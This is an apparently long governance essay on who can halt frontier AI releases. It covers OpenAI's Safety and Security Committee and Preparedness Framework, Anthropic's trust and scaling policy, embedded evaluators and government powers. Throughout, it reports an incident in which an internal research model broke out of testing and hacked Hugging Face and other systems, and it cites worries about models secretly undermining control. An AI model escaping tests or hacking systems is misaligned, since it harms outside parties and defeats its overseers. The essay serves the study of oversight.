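Much of the work on how AI developers should arrange these roles borrows from banking and corporate audit. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023), the legal scholar Jonas Schuett applied a model in which the product and research teams form the first line and manage the risks of what they build. Risk, security and compliance staff form the second line, which supports and challenges the first. Internal audit, the third line, checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board. Schuett argued that this would help companies find risks that nobody covers and help boards oversee management.

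The model provides most of the reporting line that a veto needs, and makes it someone's job to notice when the second line has stopped challenging launches. But it doesn't by itself give anyone a veto, so a second line that challenges a launch and is overruled has only given advice.

Schuett developed the third line in *AGI labs need an internal audit function* (2023), a paper about companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). The audit team would be independent of senior management, assess the company's risk practices continuously, and serve as a contact for whistleblowers. At the insurer, such a team wouldn't stop Friday's launch, but six months later it might find that the CISO had approved every product that arrived late, and tell the board. Schuett acknowledged that internal audit adds friction, costs money, and depends on people willing to find fault, and that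 there wasn't much empirical evidence for its benefits.

In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues also asked experts what these companies should do. Of the 92 people they invited from AI developers, universities and civil society, 51 replied. The survey listed 50 practices, and 98% of respondents at least somewhat agreed with each of five: risk assessment before deployment, tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits of models, safety restrictions on how people use models, and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The practice closest to a binding review was having at least two people make critical decisions about developing and deploying a model.

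The answers show what a selected group thought in the spring of 2023, long before a model broke out of a test and into other companies' systems. Respondents could also agree that a company should assess risks before deployment without agreeing on who should have the final say when the assessment is bad. Later work has been more specific about roles. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for developers of the most capable models to assign responsibility for overseeing, owning, monitoring and auditing severe risks. The executive in charge of monitoring may not also run research or product development, which gives a reviewer independence but not the power to block a release.

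### How many safe releases a veto can afford to stop

The practical objection to a binding review is that it will stop too many releases. An example with invented figures illustrates how many would be too many. Suppose a company plans 100 releases, and 4 of them have flaws that would each cost it $30 million. A reviewer with a veto stops 3 of those 4, along with some safe ones, and each stop costs $2 million in delay.

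Stopping the 3 bad releases saves $90 million and costs $6 million, a gain of $84 million. Each safe release that the reviewer stops reduces that gain by $2 million, so the power to stop releases breaks even when the reviewer has stopped 42 of the 96 safe releases. At that point, only 3 of the 45 stops, or one in fifteen, were justified. This ratio equals the $2 million cost of a stop divided by the $30 million loss that a justified stop prevents.

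A reviewer can therefore be wrong most of the time and still be worth having. But this compares a veto with no review at all, which hardly anyone proposes. If executives would already have heeded 2 of the 3 correct warnings under an advisory review, the veto prevents only one more loss. Preventing it saves $28 million after the cost of the stop, enough to cover at most 14 more stops of safe releases than the advisory review would have led to.

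| Assumption | Gain before counting safe stops | Safe stops before the gain is gone |
|---|---|---|
| Veto compared with no review | $84m | 42 |
| Same, but each stop costs $10m | $60m | 6 |
| Veto compared with advice that executives heed in 2 cases out of 3 | $28m | 14 more than under advice |
| Same, but teams hide enough that the veto catches only 2 | $0 | None |
| Veto compared with no review, with another $70m of loss to outsiders per flaw | $294m | All 96, with money left over |

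The cost of delay matters a great deal. At $10 million per stop, the reviewer can afford only 6 mistakes, so a company might sensibly allow a veto on small internal tools but hesitate to allow one on its main product. If the main product could do far more damage, the case for a veto there becomes stronger again. Counting outsiders' losses has an even larger effect. With those losses included, delaying all 100 releases for two weeks would be better than reviewing none, as long as two weeks were enough to find and fix the flaws.

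The row about hiding should worry supporters of a veto most. If a veto leads product teams to tell the reviewer less, and the reviewer therefore misses one more bad release, the veto loses its whole advantage over advice, even if it never stops a safe release. A company could look for this by checking, after each serious incident, whether the product team knew about the flaw before the review and didn't disclose it.

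## The view that the last word should lie outside management

People who hold the third view conclude that the final power to halt a release has to belong to someone the chief executive can't dismiss, because a determined chief executive can defeat any internal veto. Even with every protection that a binding review needs, the insurer's CISO still works for the chief executive. Requiring the board to approve a dismissal helps only while the board is willing to refuse the chief executive.

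The chief executive of a frontier developer may have promised the next model to investors, customers and staff. Such a chief executive is in effect the executive owner of the release, so a security team that appeals to them is appealing to the other party in the dispute. This argument applies even to chief executives who aren't reckless.

Supporters disagree about who should have the power instead of management. OpenAI has a board committee, Anthropic has a trust, both companies have given outside assessors access, and officials in Washington and Brussels have gained some influence over releases. Only some of these bodies can block the release of a particular model.

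### How OpenAI's committee got its power

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) initially included the chief executive, Sam Altman. When the board created it in May 2024, Bret Taylor chaired it, and the other directors on it were Adam D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman. Five of the company's technical and policy experts, including its head of security, also joined. According to OpenAI (2024), the committee's job was to make recommendations to the full board, beginning with a 90-day review of the company's safeguards.

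One of those recommendations was to make the committee independent. In September 2024 Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, and Altman left. D'Angelo and Seligman stayed on, as did Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had joined in June. According to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), company leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. The committee, "along with the full board", would oversee launches and could delay one until the company had dealt with safety concerns. That wording left unclear whether the committee could act alone. In February 2025, OpenAI (2025) described the power to delay as the committee's own.

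Until October 2025, the committee's power rested on a decision that OpenAI's board had made and could reverse. That changed when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose as well as shareholders. The nonprofit that controls it became the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, examined the plan for about a year, and each agreed on certain conditions not to object.

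### What the attorneys general secured

The agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) keeps the SSC in the nonprofit. It calls for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee can require safeguards, up to halting the release of a model, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee's chair may not be a director of the company but may attend all its board meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get.

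The agreement also bars the company's directors from considering shareholders' financial interests on safety and security issues. They may consider only the mission, which is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the same requirement among its conditions.

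This duty addresses the problem that better bonuses couldn't solve at the insurer, where launching on Friday paid off for the company but not for everyone. Directors with a comparable duty would have to ignore what the delay cost shareholders and count the harm to customers, so they would wait. But nobody can observe what a director considers, and a director who wants to launch can usually justify it by the mission, for instance by arguing that a model good at finding software flaws will help hospitals fix theirs.

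The power to halt is also limited, because the text mentions the release of models but not their training or testing, which is when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. The approval right may extend beyond release, since the committee oversees both development and deployment, but OpenAI hasn't published the contract.

California can take a dispute over the agreement to court, and OpenAI must notify the state before making any material change to the committee's authority. It doesn't have to give similar notice before replacing the committee's members, so a board that found the committee too strict could replace its members instead of reducing its powers.

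### Whether the committee can use its power

The most detailed criticism comes from Not For Private Gain (2026), a September report by lawyers at two advocacy groups, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and Encode AI. The lawyers found that every director of OpenAI's nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Altman had left the committee but remained on the board it belongs to. Two directors who joined both boards in July run companies that are significant OpenAI customers.

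The lawyers also pointed out that the committee consists of part-time board members and that there was no public evidence that they had dedicated staff to help them oversee the company. The Foundation had by then hired people to make grants. One of the report's signatories, Encode's Nathan Calvin, had been "cautiously optimistic" about the committee in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), provided that it could hire staff. Under the California agreement, the company must provide the people and resources that the nonprofit reasonably needs, and the nonprofit's board settles any disagreement about what is reasonable. If the committee has no staff, the most likely explanation is that the nonprofit hasn't insisted on them.

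Another complaint is that OpenAI hasn't said publicly what it counts as a "safety and security" decision. If the company wanted to double the number of customers with access to a model's hacking abilities, management could call that a commercial decision, and the committee might not hear about it. Kolter, the committee's chair, told O'Brien that the subject ranged from stolen model weights to the effects of chatbots on people's mental health, but the contract determines how far the committee's approval right extends.

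These complaints are mostly about what outsiders can't see, and the committee may be working better than it looks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) quoted a critic, Weissman, who called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Kolter has since testified that the committee formally requested two delays, which is some evidence that its power is real.

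OpenAI has answered only some of this. It didn't reply when CalMatters asked about safeguards for the Foundation's independence, according to *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). After the Hugging Face incident, it said that the SSC would oversee its investigation, but it hasn't said whether the committee knew about the earlier failures. Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in 2026 that the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization" and that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", which is an odd description given that the nonprofit's committee can overrule the company on safety.

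The main change since then is that Paul Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and the SSC in September 2026. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021, founded the Alignment Research Center and then worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government. The Foundation made him a non-voting observer on the company's board, so he and Kolter are the two members of the nonprofit's board who aren't also directors of the company.

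This meets Delaware's condition of two such directors by late October 2026. California's agreement calls for "at least one current NFP director" besides the chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board. Read strictly, "current" could mean someone who was already a director in 2025. Insisting on that would be strange, since a newcomer is likely to be more independent of the company than a director who has just left its board.

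Christiano is unlikely to approve releases without scrutiny. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. But he is one member of a committee, and his appointment doesn't give it staff or define its scope. The government also loses some of his help, because he remains a senior adviser there but will recuse himself from OpenAI matters and from all model evaluations. Christiano wants the world to judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". The committee is hard to judge by that standard because its proceedings are confidential.

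### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's arrangement gives outsiders power over the board instead of over releases. Fortune's October 2026 article *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* describes the structure in the company's filing to go public. A Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors, and its trustees may not directly hold Anthropic stock. The seven co-founders hold, through a company of their own, one share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They lose this control if fewer than three of them remain in that company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, although the company's rules allow for amending it.

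On this account, the trust can't stop a release itself, but it elects most of the directors who could. If Anthropic were about to release a dangerous model, the trustees could tell those directors their views, but the directors could ignore them.

The power to choose leaders is also a clumsy way to stop a product. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board removed Altman as chief executive, but he was back within days, after most of the staff had threatened to leave. The dispute wasn't about one release, so the comparison is loose, but it showed that a board can have the right to remove a chief executive and still be unable to keep him out. The SSC's power is better designed in this respect, because a two-week delay is a much smaller demand on a company and staff are much less likely to resign over it.

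The trust has less of a conflict of interest than the SSC. According to Not For Private Gain, the OpenAI Foundation's stake in the company is worth close to $200 billion. A delay that took 1% off the company's value would cost the Foundation about $2 billion, twice the minimum it said in March it would spend over the following year. SSC members have a legal duty to put safety first, but they sit on the board of a charity whose budget depends on OpenAI's success.

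### Assessors who can publish but not halt

A committee or a trust needs good information to do much, and both companies now let outsiders work inside them to collect some. Previously, external testers usually examined a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The testers' independence was also limited. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published.

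Anthropic announced in its October 2026 post *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. It likened the six to the examiners who work inside large banks. That comparison overstates METR's authority, because a bank examiner works for a regulator that can order the bank to stop what it is doing, while METR can only write a report.

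OpenAI signed agreements in November with four assessors, named in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is checking OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's own tests may have missed. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether those internal tests capture deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire studies what goes on inside the models and works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

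Apollo asks the broadest question, whether models might secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal, so readers will at least know where the gaps are.

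None of the four can halt a release, and critics doubt that they will get enough access. Altman had promised in September to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and Mowshowitz argues that these agreements fall well short of that. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found the pilot much more restrictive than the promise. On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* reported Apollo's complaint that OpenAI had narrowed its project, possibly too much for Apollo to reach a firm conclusion.

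Publication can still lead to a halt if someone with the power to order one reads the report in time. But OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6 Astra in under three months, so a four-month assessment may describe a model the company has already replaced. The obvious remedy is for the assessors to brief the SSC while they work. This would give the SSC some of the expertise it seems to lack and give the assessors access to someone who can order a halt.

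### What governments can hold back

Unlike a committee, a state can bind every company at once. The US government has so far relied on requests. It asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 in June, then reviewed GPT-6 Astra before its release in September. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet*, reports that the review took place under a voluntary agreement between technology companies and the Trump administration. The details aren't public, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, declined to explain the process, so outsiders can't tell whether officials could have refused the release or only commented on it.

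In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's head of global affairs, writes that frontier laboratories largely set their own rules, and calls for mandatory national requirements and independent assessment. OpenAI also wants Congress to require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate the most capable models. If CAISI had to test every frontier model but couldn't block one, it would only advise the company's chief executive, who would still decide whether to release the model.

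Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the EU market, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*. A company cannot remove this power to halt a release by changing its board, but the power applies only in the EU. A model that the Commission blocks there can still run in California, where its developer's own staff may be using it.

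The Commission's first steps have also been slow. On 4 December 2026, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, over AI agents that had escaped from tests and hacked other systems. OpenAI had disclosed its incident in July. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption excludes such tests from the law entirely, according to The Next Web's October article *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*.

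American states have mostly asked for information. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states were demanding transparency about the Hugging Face breach. California and Delaware are better placed to intervene because OpenAI has signed agreements with them, but a court case about whether OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee did its job would come long after the release.

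### Knowing too little, too late

The usual criticism of all these bodies is that they know less than the people they oversee. Invented figures for the insurer illustrate how much this could matter. Suppose the chief executive has overruled a sound objection from the CISO. The board committee has a 60% chance of hearing about it, a 70% chance of hearing before the launch if it hears at all, and a 70% chance of acting if it hears in time. It would then stop only about 29% of the launches it should stop.

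Now suppose that the CISO may go straight to the committee, and that this raises the first figure to 90%. The committee then stops 44%. If the CISO had no direct access but the members were brave enough to act on every sound warning, the share would rise only to 42%. On these figures, direct access is slightly more effective, and it is much easier to provide.

Direct access helps only if people dare to use it. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who then wrote to the SSC and two other bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they said that the way OpenAI handled their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly and to work with outside experts as before. OpenAI said that the three had broken its policies on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking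 out", according to the Associated Press's October article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*. Whoever is right about the dismissals, a committee that learns about problems from staff has reason to worry if staff become afraid to speak.

Supporters of executive control can add that outsiders know even less about the downsides of delay than the CISO does. This is a fair point about the insurer, whose customers are waiting for their money, but it is weaker for a frontier developer, whose model could harm people who never chose to use it. In any case, the outside body can leave ordinary launches to management and step in only when a security chief has formally objected and been overruled.

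The objection from competition is harder to answer. Directors outside management also know that if their company waits, a rival may not. An SSC that halts an OpenAI model doesn't stop Anthropic or Google from releasing theirs. If customers move to a rival's equally dangerous model, the halt has cost OpenAI money and made nobody safer. A conscientious director who considers only the mission could reason this way and vote to release.

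### Limits shared between companies

One reply is for the companies to stop together. On 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would rise over time, and a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* reports that the two men would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. If every developer faced the same limit, a board that enforced it would no longer hand the market to a rival.

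The plan needs a common measure of ability, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model seems to be choosing between. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of one in eight, on a suitable average, its perplexity is 8. A better model that gives it one in four has a perplexity of 4. A limit on ability would therefore set a minimum perplexity.

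Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit based on it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model better at completing tasks without making it better at predicting text.

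That last criticism is serious because reinforcement learning is the kind of training Christiano worries about most. He fears that agents trained to maximise reward will learn to undermine human control and hide what they have done. A perplexity limit could slow the companies on one measure while pushing them towards the training most likely to produce a model that breaks out of its tests.

With a better measure, someone would still have to decide whether a company's safeguards are adequate. The chief executive keeps the last word if each company judges its own. An outside body would need more access to the companies than OpenAI has so far been willing to give Apollo.

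## Who decides under the AI developers' own written rules

For now, each company judges its own safeguards under rules it wrote itself, usually called a frontier safety framework. In it, the company sets out how dangerous a model could become in fields such as hacking or biology, what protections the model would need at each level of danger, and who decides whether those protections are good enough.

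In nearly all of these documents, the chief executive or a group of senior executives decides whether to release a model, and the people who examine it can only recommend waiting. Anthropic came closest to an exception in 2025, when its policy had the chief executive and a safety officer decide jointly. OpenAI now lets its head of safety veto a training run, but not a release.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, step by step

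OpenAI is unusually explicit about who decides, which also makes the gaps in its rules easy to find. Appendix B of its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* contains most of the decision rules.

OpenAI's framework covers every frontier model the company plans to release, major new agents that only staff will use, and changes to an existing model that make its old safety reports out of date. When it is unclear whether the framework applies, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes the final decision. This is one of the few questions the group decides outright, and that authority makes it harder for a product team to pass off a launch as a minor update.

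Staff then test the model and send the SAG their Capabilities Report. The group decides whether the model has crossed a danger threshold or asks for deeper testing, for example by outside experts. The thresholds are "High", for a model that makes existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical", for one that opens up a new route. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

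A model rated High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. The SAG reads the Safeguards Report and can recommend release, ask for more evidence that the safeguards work, or find them insufficient and propose stronger ones. Its proposals should be "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still dealing with the risk. This instruction is reasonable for a company that releases models often, but it encourages the group to look for the smallest change that would let the launch go ahead.

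The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, then makes the final decision and accepts any residual risk. The board may reverse the decision, and the SSC can demand information. Leadership may also decide without the SAG, under a clause that denies the group the power to "filibuster". OpenAI has good reason to want this clause, because otherwise the SAG could block a release by failing to meet, a veto nobody meant to give it. But the clause also applies when there is no delay, so a chief executive who expects an unwelcome recommendation could decide before the SAG makes one without breaking any rule.

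Leadership also chooses the SAG's members and its chair, who makes the group's final decisions. Members serve for one year, and leadership decides whether to reappoint them. OpenAI says it wants a mix of continuity and fresh perspectives. A single three-year term would provide both, and a member who objected to the company's most important release would not depend on the chief executive for reappointment a few months later.

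The chief executive also has authority over the rules. The SAG reviews proposed changes to the framework and makes a recommendation, but leadership decides, as it does for releases. An executive who found a safeguard inconvenient could therefore accept the risk of one release without it, or remove the requirement permanently.

An override may not become public. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and reasoning, with redactions where necessary, but it doesn't promise to disclose that the SAG objected. Employees may ask for a summary of the test results and of the SAG's recommendation, and any of them can report a suspected breach of the framework. An executive who overrules the SAG must therefore expect many colleagues to hear of it, which is probably the strongest internal check on the decision.

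### When a rival releases first

The framework also lets OpenAI weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm rigorously that this has happened. It may then lower its own requirements on three conditions:

1. It judges that doing so won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the change.
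3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back this up.

The idea is that refusing to help an attacker does little good if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. How often that is true depends on details that are hard to measure. As an invented example, suppose 100 people want help with a serious cyberattack. OpenAI's model refuses 95 of them, a rival's equally capable model refuses only 60, and OpenAI is considering relaxing its safeguards so that its model refuses 65.

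| | Get help from at least one model now | After OpenAI relaxes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone OpenAI's model helps could also get help from the rival's | 40 | 40 |
| The two models' refusals are independent | 43 | 61 |

In the first case the change does no harm. In the second, 18 more people get help with an attack, because many of those the rival's model refuses now succeed with OpenAI's. The second case is worth taking seriously because separately built safeguards tend to have different weak points. OpenAI would still be stricter than its rival in both cases, so the third condition doesn't distinguish them. The outcome depends on the first condition, and the chief executive decides whether the company has met it.

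The second condition is the only place where OpenAI has to announce that it is accepting weaker protection. But whenever the SAG assesses a model's safeguards, it also considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, including any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. A rival's careless release can therefore make the SAG more lenient without anyone invoking the clause or announcing anything.

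### What OpenAI has added since

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, its document on legal compliance, sets a much lower threshold for serious harm, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. But it does not change who has the authority to release a model. When it published the document, OpenAI (2026) said that the *Preparedness Framework* "remains the foundation" of its approach.

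Under the OpenAI document of May 2026, the CISO may propose changes to the document, as may the SAG, the heads of safety systems and preparedness, the chief compliance officer, the general counsel and executive leadership. The legal department runs that process. OpenAI's CISO may well sit on the SAG, since its members are leaders from across the company, but neither framework reserves a seat for the CISO or guarantees the CISO a part in any particular release decision.

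The rules for training are stricter. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by 卜, describes guidelines that OpenAI published in September 2026. Before a large run of reinforcement learning starts or continues, the team responsible writes a safety case, a structured argument that the run is safe enough. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk, to which the team has to respond. The safety case goes to senior reviewers, any one of whom can stop the run. They include the head of research or a vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

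This review is binding. The dissenting report is a good addition because it makes someone responsible for finding flaws. The senior leader in charge of the run is also accountable for the safety case in performance reviews. If staff later discover a flaw that undermines the case, such as a new hole in the sandbox, they must start a plan to pause every run that relies on it. OpenAI calls these initial guidelines and expects them to change.

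The named reviewers oddly don't include the CISO, even though keeping a model inside its sandbox is largely a security problem. It is also odd that the head of safety can veto a model's training but can only advise once the model exists. The veto may prevent some dangerous releases, but the best evidence about a model usually comes from testing the finished version, when the head of safety can no longer use it.

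In November OpenAI described further reviews, held each time a model moves from sealed research to use by staff, or from staff to the public. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, each review covers both the model and its safeguards, and weak evidence can lead OpenAI to stop training or drop a release. The move to staff use matters because the model can then reach the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code.

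The SAG may check the decision at each stage, and the SSC oversees the process. The word "may" leaves room for a model to move on without SAG review, and the chief executive still appears to make the final decision under the new reviews. Any employee can propose that OpenAI disclose an incident in which a model misbehaved, and if staff disagree about publishing it, the SAG has the final say.

### A framework overtaken by its subject

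The *Preparedness Framework* is due for replacement. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI no longer thought the framework suited the systems it was building. eWeek reported that OpenAI was holding back its largest planned training run while it strengthened its safeguards and prepared the next version. OpenAI does not seem to have published a finished version by early December.

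The delay is awkward because OpenAI wrote in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, and Astra reached that level in September 2026 under the old text. The old text also requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI discussed the safeguards a Critical model needs in the post that gave Astra that rating, so it can argue that it met the requirement. But a blog post written for one model is a poor substitute for a general standard, because OpenAI chose the standard when it already knew which model had to meet it.

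The Hugging Face incident exposed a different weakness in the framework, which can miss models whose abilities OpenAI has misjudged. The model mainly responsible was an internal research model, roughly the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, that OpenAI never planned to release. The framework covers internal agents only if they substantially advance the frontier of what AI can do, so this one might never have come before the SAG. Nobody was monitoring it. Pachocki, the chief scientist, said the company had underestimated what the model could do, according to Constantin. OpenAI has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, which adds about 20% to the computing cost.

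### The dispute over the preparedness team

The SAG depends on other staff to test models and write the reports it reads. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. According to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI preparedness team*, the newspaper said that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. The company reportedly described this as streamlining before it sold shares to the public, and nobody appeared to have lost a job.

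OpenAI denied the Financial Times story, but the newspaper did not withdraw it. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," an OpenAI spokesperson said, adding that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety.

In both accounts, different senior people are in charge of different dangers, but the accounts disagree about whether what remains is still a team. The disagreement is partly about wording. However, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, written two months before the reported change, lists a head of preparedness separately from the head of safety systems, and the spokesperson's statement named only Jain. If nobody now holds the preparedness post, OpenAI has one fewer senior person whose main job is catastrophic risk.

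Constantin concluded that no single team had a complete view of the risks any longer. That may go too far, since Jain and the SAG could both still bring the specialists' findings together, but the worry is sensible. At Hugging Face, a model combined skill at hacking with the ability to pursue a long task unsupervised. The *Preparedness Framework* puts those two abilities on separate lists, and specialists who each watch one danger could easily miss such a combination. The reorganisation didn't change who makes the launch decision, but it may have made the advice behind it worse.

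### Anthropic's officer and the end of its pause pledge

In its first *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI. The company also committed to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer to oversee that promise.

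By 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gave the officer a share in the decision. Staff sent their reports on a model to the chief executive and the officer, who decided together whether it had crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards were adequate. The officer's duties included approving decisions about training and deployment. If the two decided to deploy a model, they had to tell the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead. The policy also promised staff a way to report suspected breaches to the officer anonymously.

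Read literally, this was a veto, since the decision needed both people to agree. The policy gave no clear rule for what would happen if they disagreed. Much would then have depended on who held the post. Jared Kaplan, who took it in October 2024, is one of the co-founders who together hold a majority of the votes on most company matters. That makes him independent of the chief executive and harder to dismiss than a hired CISO. But he is not independent of the business, because as a co-founder he has a great deal to lose if the company falls behind.

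Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in version 3.0 of the policy, introduced in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Its main reason for dropping the promise was that if a careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research on the most capable models. Anthropic also said that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements alone.

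The argument has force, and it might also persuade a conscientious board not to use its power to halt a release. But Anthropic already had rivals when it made the promise in 2023. A commitment to pause is useful mainly when pausing would hurt the company, which is also when the company will find the best reasons to abandon it.

Under the old policy, an officer who wanted to stop a release could point to text that required it. Without that text, the officer has to persuade the chief executive that stopping is wise while competitors are releasing their own models.

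In its place, Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, provides for regular Risk Reports and outside reviews of them. The policy separates Anthropic's own commitments from its recommendations for the industry, and an appendix covers commitments that relate to competitors. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review and has had to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log. These measures make a bad decision easier to detect, but they don't require anyone to delay a release.

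The version numbers imply four revisions between February and July, while OpenAI's framework has not changed since April 2025. Frequent revision is understandable when models improve this fast, but it makes it important who approves the changes. Anthropic's 2025 policy required the board to approve them after consulting the trust, whereas OpenAI leaves that decision to its leadership.

### The other developers

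Google DeepMind's rules require a safety case before the general release of a model that has passed one of the company's danger thresholds. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 leaves the judgement to an appropriate corporate governance function, without naming it. An earlier version named some internal councils as examples. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine developers, found it unclear which body at Google DeepMind could halt a release independently of its executives.

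Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* of February 2025 gives the final decision to the executive officers responsible for its AI governance programme, or their delegates. They receive the test results and a recommendation, and must consider whether the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. This is better than leaving the choice to the head of the product, because someone who runs a governance programme has less to gain from a launch. However, the people who tested the model can't block its release.

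Amazon gives its chief security officer the clearest role. Its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* of February 2025 requires the team that tests a model to report any result above a critical threshold to the chief security officer, the company's lawyers and the senior vice president in charge of the model's developers. The chief security officer therefore doesn't have to rely on the executive who wants to launch the model to pass on the warning. Senior leadership then reviews the safeguards and decides whether to launch.

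Under Meta's *Frontier AI Framework*, also from February 2025, a leadership team approves the release, requires more safeguards or asks for further testing. Meta has since published a fuller framework. xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 said the company intended to name an owner for each risk, but did little to connect those owners to a launch. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breached threshold to a decision about deployment, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

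The table compares these rules as they stood in 2025. OpenAI's are still in force, while Anthropic and others have since revised theirs. "Not stated" means the framework sets no specific rule, though a chief executive or board may still have the power under ordinary company law.

| Developer | Who reviews | Who decides | Can the reviewer block? | Named role for the security chief | Who can reverse the decision | Must an override be published? |
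|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | SAG | Chief executive or delegate | No | None in releases; may propose changes to the 2026 legal framework | Board | No, except when it weakens safeguards because of a rival |
| Anthropic | Staff, then the Responsible Scaling Officer | Chief executive and the officer together | The officer, on a literal reading | None in releases | Not stated | Not stated |
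| Google DeepMind | Internal governance bodies | An unspecified governance function | Unclear | None in releases | Not stated | Not stated |
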